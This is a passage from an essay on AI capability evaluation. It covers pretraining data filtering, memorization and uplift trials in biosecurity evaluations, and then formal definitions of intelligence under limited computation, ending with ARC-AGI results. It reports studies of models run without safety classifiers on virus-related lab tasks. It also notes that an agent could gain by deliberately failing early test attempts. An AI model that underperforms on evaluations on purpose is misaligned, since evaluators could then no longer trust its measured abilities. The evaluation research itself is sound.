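| Multiple choice, without the guessable questions | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
| Each answer rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | varies |

On the harder version, filtering lowered the model's score to the level of random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, it removed only about two-fifths of the model's gain over guessing, and the researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for picking among listed answers. To check whether filtered models were merely unfamiliar with the format, they gave filtered and unfiltered models extra practice on multiple-choice questions. Both groups' scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

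Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and found a larger effect. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. On medical text, the filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. The effect grew with model size, so within this range the larger models' greater general ability did not make up for the missing data. Today's leading models are far larger and can reason at length, so they may be better at working out information that was missing from their training data.

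These results count against discounting memorized facts in a danger score. The filtered and unfiltered models differ mainly in what they have memorized, so a discount would shrink the difference between their scores. A developer that filtered its data carefully would get less credit for doing so, and a model trained on unfiltered data would look safer than it is. Some developers already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were trained on data that leaves out large amounts of material on viruses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns that it is costly on large datasets and that filters make mistakes.

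A model that scores low from memory can still be dangerous, however. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each one with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to use them. A test from memory alone would therefore underestimate a filtered model that can search the web, so a threshold test should include the documents that a likely attacker could obtain.

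O'Brien and colleagues caution that the model probably offers limited help if the dangerous information is easy to find with a search tool, because a person could use the tool without the model.

### What a model adds

Marginal uplift is what a model adds to what a person could already find or do. Researchers measure it in trials like the simulated attacks described earlier, as the difference or ratio between success rates with and without the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends asking what additional risk a model creates compared with the tools an actor already has. The answer can differ greatly among a novice, an expert and a government.

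Measuring uplift can give less weight to knowledge that is easy to find elsewhere, without penalizing memorization. Suppose a model has memorized two harmful procedures word for word. One is easy to find online, and 30% of novices can complete it with the internet alone and 32% can with the model as well. The other is scattered across dozens of obscure papers, and the model raises the success rate from 2% to 30%. The uplift is 2 percentage points for the first procedure and 28 for the second. A penalty for memorization would treat the two identically because the model memorized both, whereas uplift depends on how hard the knowledge is to get elsewhere.

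In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They could make as many attempts as they liked but had no human guidance.

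Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (P = 0.759). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

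So the trial provides decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it. Still, leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests, so a model's high test score didn't guarantee that a novice using it would succeed in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that the internet group already had a lot of help without a model.

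Results are different when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Much of the relevant information was presumably available to the people without models too, so information can be online and still be hard to find and use. A developer should therefore check whether people manage to use public knowledge without the model before dismissing the model's knowledge of it as harmless.

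How much a model seems to add depends on the comparison group. In the laboratory trial, that group had no language models. If a developer instead lets the comparison group use last year's model, each new model may seem to add little even while the total gain keeps growing. Three successive models that each add 4 percentage points would all stay under a limit of 10, although together they add 12. Always using a comparison group without language models would avoid this.

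### Eighty percent on published items, twenty on fresh ones

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can solve the practical problems that novices run into in a hazardous kind of laboratory work. The developer has decided that a 50% success rate calls for stronger safeguards. The model solves 80 of 100 published problems, whose solutions are online, but only 20 of 100 new ones that experts wrote privately. The developer also runs a trial in which novices attempt both sets with and without the model.

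| | Published problems | Fresh problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80% | 20% |
| Novices with the internet | 75% | 5% |
| Novices with the internet and the model | 82% | 21% |
| Uplift | 7 points | 16 points |

If the threshold concerns a general ability to solve such problems, the developer should use the 20% score on the fresh problems. With 100 problems, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the model is clearly below 50%. But the developer must first check that the two sets are equally difficult, for example by giving both to experts who haven't seen either. If the experts also score 80% and 20%, the fresh problems are harder, and the gap isn't evidence of memorization.

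The 80% score is relevant to a decision about the published problems themselves, if their solutions are hazards. Even then, a percentage is a poor summary because it doesn't show which solutions the model can supply. If only 3 of the 80 would remove a serious obstacle to causing harm, the developer needs to identify those three and can ignore the rest. One such solution may be enough to require safeguards, whatever the overall score.

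A threshold for uplift should use the bottom row. The model helps novices more on the fresh problems, even though it scores much lower on them itself, because novices can already look up most of the published solutions. Whether an uplift of 16 points is too much depends on the harm in question, and the developer can't decide that by comparing 16 with the 50% line, which applies to a different measure.

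The developer should not pool the two sets, because the pooled score depends on how many problems each set contains. Pooling them here would give 100 correct answers out of 200, which is exactly the 50% threshold. With 50 published problems instead of 100, and the same success rates, the same model would score 40% and fall below the threshold.

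## Intelligence under limited computation

New test problems keep a system from scoring well by recalling stored answers, but not from scoring well by using large amounts of computation on each problem. If evaluators gave Systems A and B another 100 programs that nobody had attacked before, B might break as many as A while still using a thousand times as much computation. Theorists disagree about whether this would make B less intelligent. Some think that coping with limited computation is a large part of intelligence. Others define intelligence by results alone and treat efficiency as a separate virtue.

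### Choosing well when thinking takes time

Economists have traditionally modeled a rational agent as one that always takes the action with the best expected result, given what it knows. Finding that action takes computation, and Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. He proposed studying bounded rationality instead, focusing on systems for which "effectiveness in computation is one of the most important weapons of survival". Much of his work was about satisficing, or searching only until some option is good enough. A homeowner who decides to accept the first offer above $400,000 is satisficing. She may miss a better offer, but she doesn't have to predict every offer she might get.

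Simon and Allen Newell applied the same idea to machines, and their remark about averting explosive search was the basis of Block's Objection 8. The AI researcher Pei Wang made scarcity part of the definition of intelligence, which he describes as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Read literally, this implies that a system with enough knowledge and computing power for everything it faced would not need intelligence.

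Mathematics provides a good argument for this position. A short, simple program could find out whether a statement has a proof of n symbols or fewer by generating every possible string of that length and checking whether any of them is a valid proof. But as Aaronson points out, there are about 2<sup>n</sup> strings to check, and if n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finishes. With unlimited computation, this program would find any proof that a mathematician could find, so a large part of a mathematician's skill must be finding proofs without an exhaustive search. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that if a fast method for finding proofs existed, machines could take over mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions.

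### The best program for a given machine

Simon's work described how limited agents behave, but it didn't provide a general standard for how they should be designed. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed one. They started from the observation that no real program can always choose the best action. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and would lose on the clock. They therefore asked which program is best, rather than which action is best:

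l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L<sub>M</sub>

- **M** is the machine, with its particular speed and memory.
- **L<sub>M</sub>** is the set of all programs that M can run, and **l** is one of them.
- **E** is the set of environments the machine might face, each with a probability.
- **V(l, M, E)** is the average value of what happens when M runs l in those environments.
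- **argmax** picks out the program with the highest V, and **l<sub>opt</sub>** is that program.

An agent that runs l<sub>opt</sub> is bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. Its memory holds about 67 million bits, so it could hold any of about 2<sup>67,000,000</sup> programs. Most of them can't play legal chess, but at least one must get the best average results against human grandmasters under tournament rules. Nobody knows which program that is, but its existence means that bounded optimality is possible, even though no program can be perfectly rational.

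Another of their examples is a machine that reads postcodes to sort letters into bins. In their simulation, a neural network that runs for t seconds reads a fraction 1 − e<sup>−0.9t</sup> of the postcodes correctly. Suppose each correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and each second of delay subtracts 0.05.

| Seconds per letter | Postcodes read correctly | Value after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
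| 1 | 59.3% | 0.543 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 0.735 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 0.783 |
| 4 | 97.3% | 0.773 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 0.739 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that when each second of delay carries the same penalty, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. In this example, that procedure is the three-second network. Taking two more seconds would improve accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, worth 0.056, but would add a penalty of 0.10.

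A bounded-optimal agent doesn't necessarily use little computation, however. On a chip twice as fast, the best of these whole-second options would be 2 seconds per letter, which is as much computation as 4 seconds on the old chip. More computation becomes worthwhile because each unit of it causes less delay.

Deliberating longer can also give worse results on average when the deadline is uncertain. Russell and Subramanian consider three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure gives the best answer but meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so its average value is 0.21. The 5-second procedure meets it half the time, so its average value is 0.25. In their mail-sorting simulation, a well-chosen series of quick and slow networks did about 7% better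 than the best single network on the same hardware, at the rate of letters where both did best.

Under this theory, a slow program gets a lower value only if its slowness leads to worse results, as it does when letters pile up. For Systems A and B, this means the cost of an attack should count to the extent that it changes what happens in the world. The cost may change very little if the attacker has plenty of money and the target will stay vulnerable for months.

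Bounded optimality is a better standard for programs than for whole systems. A thermostat's chip may run the best possible program for that chip, while a supercomputer may run a mediocre one, but nobody would call the thermostat more intelligent. Russell and Subramanian proposed that it could be useful to describe AI as the study of bounded optimality, and added that this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

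### Intelligence as success across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the opposite position. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and distilled them into an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(μ,π)

- **π** is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
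- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. The agent and the environment take turns, and after each action the environment returns an observation and a reward.
- **V(μ,π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, but a trillion random digits have no short description.
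- **2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>** is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- **Σ** means adding up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favor simple environments, as Occam's razor favors simple explanations. They also favor breadth. Suppose there are three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earns half the possible reward in each scores about 0.079. A specialist that earns all the reward in the most complex environment and none in the others scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, had very low universal intelligence because it could do nothing else.

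A system that could only break into computers would score badly for the same reason, though it might be extremely dangerous. Universal intelligence is therefore a poor measure of danger, even leaving efficiency aside.

The formula contains no term for computation. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) points out that two agents that would act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more resources to choose its actions. No computer could run the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, because it considers every environment that might explain its experience and every possible future.

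Legg and Hutter's measure does reward sample efficiency. Because total reward is limited, an agent that learns slowly misses rewards that it can't make up later. In one of their example environments, the agent can choose "up" or "down", and in cycle k it gets a reward of 2<sup>−k</sup> if its action differs from the previous one. An agent that learns this in time to collect every reward from the third cycle onward receives 0.25, while one that starts collecting at the tenth cycle receives about 0.002. Legg and Hutter describe a fast learner as "data efficient". But their measure ignores compute efficiency, since an agent could spend a century thinking between actions without lowering its score.

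### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their definition of intelligence. They considered definitions such as Wang's and Newell and Simon's, and concluded that adding resource limits is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. If the limits are not fundamental, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to say that machines using it were not intelligent just because they had plenty of resources.

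They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

The "superfluous" half of the argument is weak as it stands. Some agents use far more computation than others, and an evaluator can't identify them just from knowing that every real agent has limits. The formula doesn't capture these differences indirectly either, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, however long that takes.

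The argument would be much stronger with a different setup. Schaul and colleagues prefer environments that keep running while the agent thinks, so that a slow agent misses opportunities. They also note that a designer can give larger rewards for finishing sooner. Either change would make slowness lower V, as it does for the mail sorter, so a separate penalty would be superfluous.

The "wrong" half succeeds against some definitions. It is a serious problem for Wang's definition if that definition disqualifies systems with ample resources from being intelligent. It also works against definitions that divide ability by resources. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human's about 1,300, so on a measure of ability per gram, the rat in the example would be about 650 times as intelligent as a person with the same abilities. Legg and Hutter raise a similar objection to a definition by W. D.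 Smith, which uses only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They argue that if a breakthrough allowed agents to solve harder problems as well, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

But the rat doesn't count against bounded optimality, which concerns what the best program for a particular brain would achieve and doesn't reward an agent for having a small brain. A supporter could say that the rat and the human are equally capable and that the rat's brain is much better designed, which seems the natural way to describe such a rat anyway.

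In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, however, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that natural selection is less intelligent than human engineers, even though it has produced eyes, wings and brains. Someone who looked only at those results might conclude otherwise, but natural selection had 3.85 billion years to produce them. Yudkowsky argues that engineers with that much time and the chance to run 10<sup>44</sup> experiments would have produced something overwhelmingly better.

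Legg and Hutter have a partial answer to this. Natural selection uses a huge number of trials, and their measure already penalizes an agent that needs so many to learn. A harder case would be a person who learns from the same evidence as a good physicist and reaches the same conclusions, but takes fifty years to think about each one. If the environment waits for each response, their formula gives the two the same score. Many people would hesitate to call them equally intelligent, although they might agree that the slow thinker could eventually do everything the physicist can.

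Examples like these may never settle whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on computation. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that such a definition can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. Carnap judged definitions by their similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning how much they help scientists discover and explain. The rat argument is based on ordinary usage, while the case for including limits depends more on fruitfulness, since limits explain why proof search and chess require any cleverness.

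Carnap also found that people arguing about probability often used the same word for two concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. Some people may similarly use "intelligence" to mean what a system can achieve, and others to mean how well it uses its resources. Legg and Hutter say a key goal of AI is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. That goal only makes sense if one can measure intelligence before dividing by the computation.

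### Adding up length and running time

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to put computation into the formula. One of the oldest tools for this is Kt complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the length of the shortest program that produces something, even if the program would take longer than the age of the universe. Levin's version adds the logarithm of the running time:

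Kt(x) = the minimum of l(p) + log<sub>2</sub> t(p), over all programs p that produce x

Here l(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Suppose x is a random-looking answer 1,000 bits long. One program, only 100 bits long, finds x by a search that takes 2<sup>60</sup> steps, or about 36 years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. Its total is 100 + 60 = 160. Another program stores the answer and prints it. It needs at least 1,000 bits for the answer and takes perhaps 1,000 steps, which add about 10, so its total is a little over 1,000.

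Kt therefore penalizes storage much more heavily than search, since one more stored bit raises Kt as much as doubling the running time. The 100-bit program would have to run for more than 2<sup>910</sup> steps before its Kt was as high as that of storing the answer.

This exchange rate reflects the work of finding an unknown program by trying every candidate. There are about 2<sup>l</sup> programs of l bits, so running each for t steps would take about 2<sup>l</sup> × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of that is l + log<sub>2</sub> t, so Kt roughly measures how hard it would be to discover the answer from scratch. It is a much weaker measure of how hard the answer is to use once somebody has the program. In the example, the stored answer is available in 1,000 steps, while the search takes decades.

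This matters if someone wants to use Kt to discount dangerous capability. System B's thousandfold higher spending would add only about 10 bits to its Kt compared with System A, assuming that spending is proportional to running time. System C, which stores 60 attacks written by experts, would have a very high Kt if those attacks came to hundreds of thousands of bits, even though they are the cheapest and easiest to carry out.

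Researchers have mostly used Kt to grade tasks rather than agents. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses it to measure the difficulty of questions like those in IQ tests. For example, the series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has a complexity of 14. In 2007, Legg and Hutter wrote that the C-Test's definition of intelligence was the only formal one they knew of that had led to a usable test. They also suggested replacing K with Kt in their own formula, since nobody can compute K exactly. That would give less weight to environments that take a long time to simulate, but it wouldn't lower an agent's score for taking a long time to think.

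### Dividing by the resources used

A more direct approach is to divide an agent's success by what it spent. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel introduced a measure of this kind, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). With the subscripts left out, the formula is:

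Π<sub>Eff</sub>(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g,μ) τ(T) η(Q) V / Q

- **ν(μ)** is the weight of an environment, and **γ(g,μ)** is the weight of a goal g in that environment. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Goertzel lets the evaluator choose these weights to suit the world the agent will actually face.
- **τ(T)** is 1 if T is a sensible length of time over which to judge the goal, and 0 if it isn't.
- **V** is how well the agent can be expected to achieve the goal.
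- **Q** is the amount of resources it uses, with time, memory and energy combined into one number, and **η(Q)** is the probability that it uses that amount.

For a single goal and a known computing time, the measure is V divided by Q. Schaul and colleagues call this approach "seriously flawed" because it can be exploited by a "hyperactive" agent, which acts at random but extremely fast. The agent achieves very little, but dividing by a tiny amount of time gives it a high score.

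The same thing would happen in a test of hacking ability. A script could try the password "admin" on each of the 100 programs in the example and get into one of them, at a cost of a hundredth of a cent per attempt.

| System | Programs broken | Cost per program attempted | Success rate divided by cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password script | 1 | $0.0001 | 100 |
| System A | 60 | $5 | 0.12 |
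| System B | 60 | $5,000 | 0.00012 |

By this measure, the script is more than 800 times as capable as System A. This measure is the inverse of cost per success, so System A's $8.33 per success equals 0.12 successes per dollar. Cost per success is useful for finding out what an attack costs, but it can't show that System A breaks 59 programs that the script can't, no matter how many times someone runs it.

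Subtracting a penalty works better than dividing, but only if low cost earns no extra points. The discount in the earlier example took off ten points for each tenfold increase in spending above $1, so the script kept its score of 1. If the rule also added ten points for each tenfold saving below $1, the script would score 41 and overtake System B's 23.

Researchers have also proposed ratios that use energy. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) bases a measure of energy efficiency on Legg and Hutter's score, or on a more practical version that uses a finite list of tasks. The measure is useful for comparing the power needs of systems with similar abilities, but ranking all systems by it would bring back the problem of the password script. Djordjevic divides the useful structure that a system learns by the energy it dissipates in learning. A model that has stopped learning would score zero however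 capable it was, which is one reason he measures capability separately.

Goertzel suggests avoiding this problem by treating success and low resource use as separate objectives instead of dividing one by the other. One system then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. System A ranks above System B because it breaks as many programs for less money. Neither System A nor the script ranks above the other, because System A breaks more programs but the script is cheaper. This approach is close to the separate measure. It avoids absurd rankings but leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

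### Comparing systems at the same budget

Yudkowsky also began with a ratio, proposing in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) to divide a system's "optimization power" by the resources it needed. *Measuring Optimization Power* calculates the numerator by counting the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, by the system's own preferences, and dividing by the number of possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* expresses this fraction in bits by taking its negative base-2 logarithm, so each additional bit means the fraction is half as large. If a system gets the second-best of eight outcomes, the fraction is 2/8 and its optimization power is 2 bits.

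The definition became fairly influential. For example, *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, describes general intelligence as the capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization. But by then Yudkowsky had already conceded, in response to the economist Robin Hanson, that dividing by resources was "very naive". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations, and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same for both. However, an 80-bit target is about a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) times smaller than a 40-bit one, so random guessing would need about a trillion times as many tries to hit it. The second mind hits it with only twice the computation, so it is probably much better designed.

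Yudkowsky fell back on the more modest idea of ranking a mind higher if it performs better with the same resources. He accepted that this might provide only a partial ordering, without a number for each mind. A reader of the post pointed out that, in his example, nobody knows how either mind would do with the other's resources. The 40-bit mind might achieve 90 bits with two trillion operations, or it might not improve at all.

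Schaul and colleagues also settled on equal resources, but for a different reason. They rejected ratios because of hyperactive agents, and instead give every agent the same total time budget, which they suggest counting in processor instructions. The agent can spend part of the budget learning and decides when to start the evaluation. It can't switch back to learning, and only its average reward during the evaluation counts. Because the score is an average, an agent can't gain by rushing through a huge number of episodes. The separate learning phase also removes an incentive to fail deliberately at the start, which could earn an agent a high score if evaluators rewarded improvement from early attempts to later ones.

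They put Hernández-Orallo's work in the same group. In 2010, he and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" intelligence test intended for both very slow and very fast systems. An examiner can stop the test at any point, and the estimate becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, with a stated resource budget B. Under this definition, saying that a system "is general" without giving a budget is incomplete, because whether it is general can depend on the amount of computation. Performance need not rise smoothly with B, and may level off, hit a bottleneck or jump suddenly. The paper also offers a stricter version, based on the level of performance the system reaches on nearly all of the tasks. A system that does very well on half the tasks and fails the rest could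 have a good average but would do badly on this version.

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality fixes the machine before comparing programs, much as the budget rule fixes the attacker's spending limit. This approach handles both the password script and the rat. With a budget of $100 per program, the script still breaks one program and System A still breaks 60. A rat with human abilities gets a human score.

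The theory can't provide the budget. Russell and Subramanian take the machine as given, because an engineer designing a mail sorter knows which chip it will use. But an evaluator testing for danger doesn't know which attacker will get hold of the system. The choice of budget can decide whether System B crosses the threshold, so it requires evidence about who the attackers are and what resources they have.

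## Learning from few examples as the measure of intelligence

The theories in the last section concern how much computation an intelligent system should need, while François Chollet focuses on how much information it should need. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Legg and Hutter's measure also favors fast learners, but only because slow ones miss rewards, whereas Chollet makes fast learning the definition itself. He published a set of puzzles to test for it, which grew into the ARC-AGI tests. By the end of 2025, four leading AI companies were reporting scores on them.

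### How developers can buy skill

Someone who plays chess very well is probably good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because developers can increase a machine's skill without making it better at learning. They can build in their own knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or supply practically unlimited training data.

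Chollet's example of the second way is a table that stores every past situation with a suitable action. In a new situation, the program repeats the action stored for the most similar one. Unlike Block's table, it can handle a new case if a similar one is stored. More data never makes it better at handling unfamiliar cases, but it could master any video game because developers can generate as much play as they need. In 2019, he thought deep learning models worked in much the same way.

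### The formula

Chollet gives one formula for systems that only have to reach a sufficient level of skill, and a similar one for the highest skill a system can reach. The first is:

I = Avg [ ω<sub>T</sub> θ<sub>T</sub> Σ P<sub>C</sub> × GD / (P + E) ]

- **Avg** is the average over all tasks T in the **scope**, which is the range of tasks the evaluator cares about. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale and recommends tasks that matter to people.
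- **θ<sub>T</sub>** is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and **ω<sub>T</sub>** is the value the evaluator places on reaching it.
- **P<sub>C</sub>** is the probability of a particular curriculum C, meaning a sequence of training examples, responses and feedback. **Σ** adds up the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that gets there only half the time loses about half the credit.
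- **GD** is the generalization difficulty. It is the fraction of the solution still missing after one combines the system's initial state with the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
- **P** stands for priors, the fraction of the solution that the system contains before training.
- **E** stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the length of the solution.

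The last three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. If someone with access to the untrained system would need only 700 bits to specify that program, P is 0.3.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty, the least intuitive term, with points on a line that a program has to label true or false. In training, the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true. The rule "true if greater than zero" is very short and fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one would get it right, though it takes longer to write down. The task has some generalization difficulty because the shortest rule that fits the training points fails on a new one. The example also shows that a shorter program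 doesn't always generalize better.

Suppose two systems learn the same task, which has a 1,000-bit solution, and both always reach the required skill. The value of that skill is 1. One system is a fast learner and the other is a drilled learner. The drilled learner's developers built a lot of knowledge into it and then trained it on a huge number of examples.

| | Fast learner | Drilled learner |
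|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution built in | 100 | 600 |
| Relevant bits received in training | 900 | 1,400 |
| Bits still missing from the simplest training solution | 500 | 100 |
| Priors plus experience | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The drilled learner started out lacking only 400 bits of information, but it received 1,400 by Chollet's measure, which counts information again if the system failed to absorb it the first time. This doubles the denominator of its score. The drilled learner's developers also left it only a fifth as much to work out as the fast learner had. The fast learner therefore scores ten times as high, even though the two are equally skilled at the task.

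System C, with its stored list of 60 attacks, would score about zero on those 60 programs because it has nothing left to work out. Spending $5,000 on each program would not lower System B's score, because the formula has no term for computation. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. He says researchers could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk, but in 2019 he thought efficiency with information was the most useful target for research.

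### Puzzles with three examples

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), instead uses tasks that each show about three pairs of colored grids. In each pair, a hidden rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colors.

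Every ARC task has a different rule, so practice on other tasks shouldn't help much. The tasks use no language and assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as small numbers, the difference between inside and outside, and the idea that objects persist. Children have this knowledge by about age four. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. ARC therefore compares systems given the same number of examples, much as Schaul and colleagues proposed comparing them given the same amount of processor time.

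Limiting the number of examples doesn't prevent brute force. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in a high-compute run. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of that run at $4,500 a task. About a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, about 1/390 of the cost.

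Vahdati and colleagues attribute the fall largely to fewer parallel attempts. The o3 run made 1,024 attempts at each task, at about $4.40 per attempt. GPT-5.2 Pro cost more than that for a whole task, so the price of a single attempt may hardly have fallen. Reaching the same score with far fewer attempts is still an improvement, but it is weak evidence that each unit of computation became cheaper or more productive.

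Chollet's organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its tasks require more steps of reasoning, and its designers tried to make brute-force search less effective. That year's competition allowed each entry about $50 of computation for 120 tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won with a score of 24.03% at $0.20 a task. The entry was cheap to run, but it relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues say that the winning teams needed hundreds of thousands of them. By Chollet's standard, much of the skill came from this data rather than from an ability to learn from few examples.

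CompressARC, which won third prize for a paper in the same competition, took the opposite approach. It is a neural network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from scratch on each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card, but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2. It used extremely little data but performed much worse than the leading models. Anyone ranking it against the NVIDIA entry has to decide how much weight to give data efficiency relative to performance.

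Cost per task can also be a poor guide to how much computation a task requires. Chollet and colleagues describe one ARC-AGI-1 task on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The ARC Prize Foundation nevertheless plots cost beside score, and its *Leaderboard* calls the relationship between them a key measure of efficiency. This idea of efficiency is broader than the one in Chollet's formula, which ignores computation.

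*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released in December. The table below shows them with two scores that Vahdati and colleagues found in early 2026: the best on ARC-AGI-1 and the best by a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2.

| Test | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | $7.17 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
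| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 competition | Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model | 91.25% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3, with a provider's own software | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | not given |

The winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release a fourth version of ARC-AGI in early 2027.

### Counting moves

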